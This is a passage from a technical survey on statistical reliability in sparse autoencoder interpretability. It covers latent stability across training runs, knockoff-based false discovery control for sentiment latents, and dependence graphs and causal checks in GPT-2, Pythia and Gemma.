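The SAEs trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the references. Reconstruction quality is therefore a poor guide to whether another run would find the same latents.

Even a cut-off of 0.7 can accept an equal blend of two features as a match for either one, but matches are usually closer than that. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Lim, Dasari and colleagues checked whether matched latents on Pythia-70M were active on the same tokens. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

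The shared proportion of latents can rise partly because fewer latents are live. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs. The shared proportion of live latents rose from under 2% to about 35%, but at k = 40 the penalty also cut the number of live latents from 16,384 to about 1,700. The number of shared latents therefore grew from at most 330 to about 600, a much smaller relative increase than in the shared proportion.

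Lim and colleagues add that using the same data order for every seed probably makes features easier to match across seeds. Both their runs and Paulo and Belrose's did this, so the published overlaps may be higher than they would be with reshuffled data.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the reproducibility of each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. This method let several latents match the same direction, but one-to-one matching gave almost identical results.

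The average reappearance rate was about 75%, but few latents had rates close to it. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. The proportions of stable and unstable latents depend on the type of SAE.

| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
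|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |

The L1 SAE is the most stable and reconstructs least accurately. It may be more stable because, when two codes fit equally well, the L1 penalty favours the one with the smaller sum of activations, which settles ties the same way on every run. TopK does not distinguish between two such codes if both use k latents. Favouring smaller sums also causes absorption, so the added stability need not bring the dictionary closer to the true features.

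More training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable latents matter by switching off random sets of latents. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Switching off the unstable sets still reduced explained variance only slightly and had a modest effect on GPT-2's next-token predictions, while switching off the stable sets did much more damage.

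These are averages over ordinary text, so a latent for a rare but important concept would also have little effect on them. The descriptions of the unstable latents suggest that most represent something more mundane. Among latents with reasonably accurate automatic descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Typical unstable latents responded to words beginning with "Tro" or containing "cran".

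Measuring stability also revealed a failure that automatic descriptions did not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still received descriptions that predicted their activity well, but very few were stable.

Researchers can also use the reappearance rates to build a better dictionary, much as stability selection builds a better set of variables. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest rates and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. Some of its latents moved towards less reproducible directions during the extra training, which suggests that these directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

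### Choosing a group instead of a single variable

A variable can be unstable because it is irrelevant or because another variable can replace it. Faletto and Bien (2022) study the second case in *Cluster Stability Selection*. They simulated ten noisy copies of one important hidden variable, along with ten weaker variables that also mattered. On each half of the data, the lasso tends to select one copy more or less at random, so each copy is selected around 10% of the time, while the group is selected close to 100% of the time. Ordinary stability selection therefore ranked the copies below many of the weaker variables.

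To solve this, Faletto and Bien count how often the selector chooses at least one member of a group, and they prove that error guarantees like the original ones still hold. Their method can establish that a group matters, but not which member does. The groups must also be known or estimated in advance.

When the alternatives are blends and not copies, the more suitable unit is the space they span. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) averages, over many half-samples, the projection onto the space spanned by the selected variables. The same idea applies to dictionaries. Suppose that half of the training runs learn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other half learn the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Each direction appears in only half of the runs, but every run spans the same plane, so the plane is perfectly stable. (A cut-off of 0.7 would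 hide the disagreement, because the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.71.)

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable latents. The main axes of one run's unstable latents described another run's unstable latents almost as well as that run's own axes did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked nearly as well on other runs.

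The effect also appeared in synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 features in nearly every run. The 20 in the plane had an average reappearance rate of about 0.25, although the runs agreed on the plane itself far more closely than expected by chance.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the evidence from the synthetic example, because even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59% of the squared length of a typical vector in 768 dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues say that ambiguity within a shared subspace need not explain every unstable latent. A subspace this large is also much less informative for interpretation than a group of five similar latents.

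Lim and colleagues found that latents with similar neighbours were more likely to reappear across runs, although they had expected these crowded latents to vary more. A latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours was the best single predictor of its stability, much better than how often it was active. Crowded latents also matched the activity of their counterparts in other runs most closely, so they were not being matched to a neighbour by accident. A likely explanation is that crowded regions correspond to important concepts that every run represents in detail.

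### Why the error bound does not carry over

Treating one SAE's 16,384 latents as the candidates would make the bound useless for the 96 runs, even if its assumptions held. A mean reappearance rate of 0.75 corresponds to q = 12,288, and with π = 0.95 the formula allows up to 10,240 false latents, which is more than the total of about 8,600 stable latents.

Stability selection's error guarantees do not carry over to training runs that differ only in their seed, because those runs share the same data. The proof squares the probability of selecting a false variable, which requires the two halves of the data to be independent. Suppose a false latent appears in every run on 5% of possible training sets and in no run on the others. Two seeds that share a training set would then both learn it 5% of the time, whereas two independent runs would both learn it 0.25% of the time. Adding more seeds would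 not reveal that the latent is false, since it would appear in every run on that training set.

Training each SAE on a separate set of documents would fix this part of the problem, and there is enough text to do it. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same directions if training reaches the optimum and all optimal dictionaries have the same directions. The second condition is a form of identifiability, and whether it holds is in doubt.

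A harder problem is that an SAE has no predefined list of candidates. In regression, p counts variables that existed before the analysis began. The directions an SAE could learn form a continuum, and a latent becomes a candidate only after a run has learned it. There is therefore no sensible random-guessing rate to use as a baseline. A random direction would almost never match a latent from another run, so any latent that reappears does far better than chance, whether or not it is a true feature.

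Finally, all the runs have the same architecture, loss and sparsity level, so they have the same biases. If the loss favours a latent for "short" that has absorbed "starts with S", every run may learn that latent. Some false latents are then far more likely to appear than others, which violates exchangeability. Shah and Samworth's theorem does not cover these latents, because it applies only to candidates that a run rarely selects.

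A high reappearance rate is good evidence that a latent is not an accident of the starting weights, and the random GPT-2 shows that this is worth knowing. A high rate does not show that the latent's direction is correct, or that the latent will be active on the same tokens in every run. Nelson and colleagues found that runs agreed much less on which latents were active than on the latents' directions.

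A latent that recurs in few runs may still represent a true feature. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data with 80 true features. The average similarity was 0.95 between the true features and their best-matching latents, but only 0.77 between runs. The spare latents made it possible to represent the same feature well in several ways, and different runs learned different ones.

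Repeated training runs can expose only errors that depend on something the researcher varies. Changing the documents, dictionary size, k and type of SAE along with the seed is therefore a more demanding test than changing the seed alone. Even that test may not detect absorption, which Chanin and colleagues found in both L1 and TopK SAEs.

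## Testing which dictionary features predict an outcome

Researchers often want to know which latents in a trained dictionary are related to an external label, such as whether a film review is positive. This is an ordinary regression problem, with the latents as the variables and the label as the response. The candidate latents are fixed before the analysis starts, which was not the case when comparing training runs.

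### Why the best of thousands of latents is often a false discovery

Suppose an SAE has 32,768 latents and none of them is related to the label. Testing each one at the usual 5% level still produces about 1,640 "significant" latents. If 100 latents are related to the label and the tests find them all, about 94% of the significant latents are still false discoveries.

A researcher who reports only the best latent can still be reporting a chance correlation. With 200 labelled texts, the correlation between an irrelevant latent and the label has a standard deviation of about 0.07, but the largest of 32,768 such correlations is likely to be near 0.3. A description of that latent could still be accurate, because chance affects only its relation to the label.

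Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, but it misses many weaker latents. A more lenient standard is the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among the selected variables (counted as zero if the method selects nothing). *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) gives the example of a method that makes 100 discoveries at a rate of 10%, so roughly 10 at most should be false. The rate is an average over repetitions of the study, so a single study can produce more false discoveries than that.

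The standard way to control this rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values and sets the cut-off according to how many latents pass it. At a rate of 10%, it selects 100 of 32,768 latents only if the hundredth smallest p-value is at most 0.0003. About 10 irrelevant latents would pass that cut-off by chance.

### Relevance given the other latents

A latent for exclamation marks may be more active in positive reviews only because enthusiastic reviewers use more of them. Testing each latent separately would select it. Under the stricter definition in *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016), a variable is irrelevant, or null, if it gives no further information about the response once all the other variables are known. If another latent already captures the enthusiasm, the exclamation mark latent is null.

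Separate tests can also miss relevant variables. Suppose two latents are each active on a random half of the texts, and the label is positive when exactly one of them is active. Neither latent is correlated with the label, but together they determine it.

The stricter definition is a problem for SAEs because their dictionaries often contain near-duplicate latents. If two latents always have the same activation, each is null given the other, even if the concept they share determines the label. A latent's relevance therefore depends on which other latents are in the test, and splitting a concept across several latents can make each of them harder to detect.

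Reliable p-values for this definition are also hard to obtain. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no labels, with 500 observations of 200 variables and labels assigned by coin flips. An irrelevant variable's p-value should be below 0.001 in 1 of every 1,000 simulations, but it was in about 15 of every 1,000.

### How knockoffs work

Knockoffs avoid p-values by giving every variable a decoy to compete with. The method has three steps.

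1. Build a decoy for each variable without looking at the labels. Swapping any set of variables with their decoys must leave the joint distribution of all the variables and decoys unchanged. Each decoy therefore has the same correlations with the other variables as its original does.
2. Fit one model, such as the lasso, to the originals and decoys together. Let W be the absolute size of the original's coefficient minus that of its decoy's.
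3. Select every variable whose W is at least t, where t is the smallest positive cut-off that satisfies

(1 + number of variables with W ≤ −t) / (number of variables with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and q is the target false discovery rate.

A null variable and its decoy are interchangeable, so W is equally likely to be positive (the original wins) or negative (the decoy wins). The number of decoys that win by at least t therefore estimates the number of null variables that do. Suppose 40 originals and 6 decoys win by at least 0.5. The estimated false discovery rate is (6 + 1)/40, or 17.5%, which is too high for a target of 10%. If 30 originals and 2 decoys win by at least 0.8, the estimate is (2 + 1)/30, or 10%, so the method can select those 30 originals. Because of the added 1, a method with a 10% target selects either at least ten variables or none.

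Barber and Candès proved their original guarantee for linear regression with normal noise and more observations than variables. Candès and colleagues' version allows any relation between the variables and the response and any number of variables, but it requires the joint distribution of the variables to be known. This looks like a good trade for SAEs, because labels are scarce but researchers can compute latent activations on as much unlabelled text as they like.

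If the variables have a joint normal distribution, their means and covariances are enough to draw exact decoys. When two variables have a correlation of 0.5, each decoy can be uncorrelated with its original. When the correlation is 0.9, the simplest construction gives each decoy a correlation of 0.8 with its original, which makes it harder for a relevant variable to score higher than its decoy. Candès and colleagues warn that with many variables this construction makes decoys nearly indistinguishable from the originals, so the method finds very few relevant variables.

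### Sentiment latents in Pythia-70M

Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar applied the method to an SAE in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*. The SAE had 32,768 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, and the data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, built normally distributed decoys using the simplest construction, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. At a target rate of 10%, the method selected 129 latents, each of which beat its decoy by at least 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 decoys beat their latents by that much.

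Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim does not follow, because controlling false discoveries does not limit how many relevant latents the method misses. It appears to have missed some here. Of the 512 latents, 332 beat their decoys and 180 did not. If null latents win half the time, at most about 360 are null, so at least about 150, or roughly 30%, are relevant.

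The study also reports that the average W of the selected latents is 5.4 times the average absolute W of the rest. Some of this gap is automatic because the method selects the latents with the highest W. Selecting the top quarter of random, normally distributed values would give a ratio of about 2.

If the decoys are valid, the latents with the most negative W are null latents whose decoys scored higher by chance, because a decoy contains no information about the label beyond what the originals provide. Enkhbayar instead interprets these latents as misleading patterns. The sentiment classifier's 77.4% accuracy is weak support for the selection because it was measured on the same sentences used to train the classifier.

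The choice of 512 latents did not use the labels, so it does not itself bias the test. But it does limit the conclusion, because a selected latent may provide information that one of the 32,256 excluded latents would have made redundant.

### Normal decoys for variables that are mostly zero

The guarantee depends on how well a normal distribution describes the latents, and the fit is poor. Three of the ten highest-ranked latents in Enkhbayar's study were active on fewer than 30% of the sentences, and one on only 5%. Suppose a latent has strength 2 on 5% of texts and is exactly zero on the rest. A normal decoy with the same mean and variance is almost never exactly zero and is negative on about 41% of texts, so it is easy to distinguish from the original.

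This mismatch can give null latents an advantage. Suppose a review is positive whenever a latent for praise exceeds 2, and a latent for the word "superb" is active only on some of those reviews. The "superb" latent is null because the strength of the praise latent already determines the label. But a logistic regression can't reproduce the sharp cut-off at 2 from the praise latent alone, and adding the "superb" latent helps. Its normal decoy has the same correlation with the praise latent, but helps less because it also varies on reviews where the praise latent is below 2. The "superb" latent therefore wins more than half the time, so the number of winning decoys underestimates the number of false discoveries.

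*Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) proves a bound on the false discovery rate when the decoys are built from a wrong distribution. For each null variable, take the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the data and the probability of the same data with that variable and its decoy swapped. If this value is at most ε for every null variable, the false discovery rate is at most q·e^ε, where q is the target rate. With a target of 10%, the bound is 11% for ε = 0.1, 20% for ε = 0.7, and about 100% for ε = 2.3, where it no longer guarantees anything. The value is a sum over all observations, so with 4,096 sentences, an average of 0.0006 per sentence is enough to reach 2.3. The theorem also assumes that the true and assumed distributions allow the same values, which rules out normal decoys for latents with exact zeros.

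The bound covers the worst case, so the actual rate may be much lower. *Relaxing the Assumptions of Knockoffs by Conditioning* (2019) tested normal decoys on 1,000 variables that almost always equalled −2, 0 or 2, and the false discovery rate stayed close to or below its 20% target. But the response in that test was a linear function of the variables, so the problem with "superb" could not arise. *ARK* (2023) proves that the rate can stay under control as data accumulate even when the measure used by Barber and colleagues does not become small.

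However, Barber and colleagues cite examples where decoys that match only means and covariances fail because the variables have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are relatively common. Rare latents also have heavy tails. Kurtosis, a standard measure of heavy tails, is 3 for a normal variable and about 18 for the latent that is active on 5% of texts. The true rate in Enkhbayar's study could therefore be well above the 10% target.

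Better decoys are possible. *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) builds them from mixtures of normal distributions, and *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) trains a neural network to generate them and provides tests that detect invalid ones. For SAE latents, a natural first step would be to model whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. Researchers could also measure the error rate directly by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from a few known latents, and counting how many other latents the method selects.

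### Testing concepts one at a time

Some questions do not require the stricter definition of relevance. Carlson's *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) considers experiments in which a random half of the participants receive some information and everyone then writes a response. An SAE records which of about 10,000 concepts appear in each response, and a test compares how often each concept appears in the two groups. If the information leads people to use more exclamation marks, that is a real effect, even if their enthusiasm also rises.

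Carlson's method controls the probability of making k or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses k. With k = 5 and a 5% level, the chance of five or more false discoveries is at most 5%. The method uses resampling to account for dependence between the concepts, so it requires neither decoys nor a model of the latents' joint distribution. Carlson proves that the guarantee holds approximately in large samples, even when concepts far outnumber responses.

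### Dependence graphs among latents

The response can also be another latent. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* studies the nodewise lasso, which takes each variable in turn as the response and selects the others that help predict it. The resulting graph connects variables that remain related after accounting for the rest. For normally distributed variables, under suitable conditions, the graph converges to the true pattern of conditional dependence as the amount of data grows.

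A post titled *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* applies this to Gemma 2 27B, using a 131,000-latent SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs. The author first screened pairs of latents by correlation, then ran the nodewise lasso on 30 random samples of web text. For each run's control, the author shuffled every latent's activations separately to destroy any relation between latents. The table shows how many edges appeared in at least a given number of runs.

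| Runs | Edges found | Expected from shuffled data | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 15,165 | 1 | under 0.01% |
| 30 | 302 | 0 | 0% |

With billions of possible pairs, nearly all the edges from a single run could be due to chance, but requiring an edge to appear twice removes most of the chance edges. The 302 edges found in every run formed small groups of latents, such as one for possessive pronouns and another for forms of "to be". Many of the smallest groups appeared to be duplicates.

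These error rates apply to a weaker claim than the graph seems to imply. Shuffling removes every relation between latents, so the control shows how many edges would appear if all the latents were independent, not how many edges join latents that are related only through a third latent. Knockoffs would be a stricter control because they preserve the correlations between variables. The author also cautions that the activations are not normally distributed and that stable edges do not show that the latents represent the model faithfully.

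*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* applies a similar method to Gemma Scope SAEs, using general web text and a biology dataset. The resulting graphs were stable under resampling. Neither the cosine similarity of the latents' directions nor the raw correlation of their activations explained the graphs well. Such graphs could help with near-duplicate latents by identifying groups to test together.

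### Using latents to propose hypotheses

Error control matters less if the latents only suggest ideas for a later test. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) that SAEs are most useful for suggesting such ideas. When the concept is known in advance, simpler methods tend to do better. In one evaluation they cite, covering 113 classification tasks, SAE latents did not improve on classifiers trained directly on the activations.

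SAEs are useful here because they supply a long list of candidate concepts. Movva and colleagues use the lasso to select latents from this list and turn them into hypotheses, such as that headlines about protests attract more readers. Peng and colleagues report that this procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, including prompting a language model directly, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* adds variables chosen by the researcher to the selection step, to look for latents that predict the outcome after accounting for those variables.

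The hypothesis is about protests, so people or a language model can label which new headlines are about protests and test the hypothesis without the SAE. An unreliable latent, such as one that misses some protests because of absorption, then does little harm. The new test also needs to correct only for the hypotheses it includes. Dividing 5% by 20 hypotheses gives a p-value cut-off of 0.0025, whereas dividing by 32,768 gives 0.0000015. This is probably the safest use of an SAE for studying text, provided that the new headlines were not used to select or describe the latents.

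### Predicting a label, matching a feature and affecting the model

Even with perfect decoys, the guarantee in Enkhbayar's study would cover only the claim that most of the selected latents each provide information about sentiment that the other 511 do not. This would not establish that the selected latents match true features, because a latent that blends two features or has a random direction can also carry unique information about a label. Knockoffs could correctly select latents even from Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with frozen random decoders, which identified concepts nearly as well as trained SAEs.

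The guarantee also does not show that the model uses the latents. The labels in Enkhbayar's study describe the reviews rather than Pythia-70M's behavior, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that the selected latents may not be causally important. Using the model's output as the response variable would not show this either. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in which two coordinates are always equal but the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that observed activations and outputs cannot determine the effect of moving activations in a direction in which they did not vary.

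Guo and colleagues tested how much this matters on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They selected one set of latents using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which corrects for multiple testing, with an importance score that accounts for dependence between latents. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the larger Gemma model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the top-ranked latent barely changed this probability, but switching off the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the overall results.

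The broader comparison used the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the activation. For latents whose removal had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, while a linear probe was correct in only 17% to 35%. The test's design partly explains the probe's low score, because the probe read only the last token and so predicted no change for latents active only on earlier ones. Each of these predictions counted as an error.

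Computing the gradient requires only one backward pass per prompt, so it takes little compute to check latents that a statistical test has selected. The gradient is accurate for small changes, but for most latents it became unreliable when the change was five times the latent's largest observed activation. Claims about large interventions therefore need to be tested by running those interventions. These experiments also need error control because, as Enkhbayar points out, testing 512 interventions without correction would again produce too many false positives.
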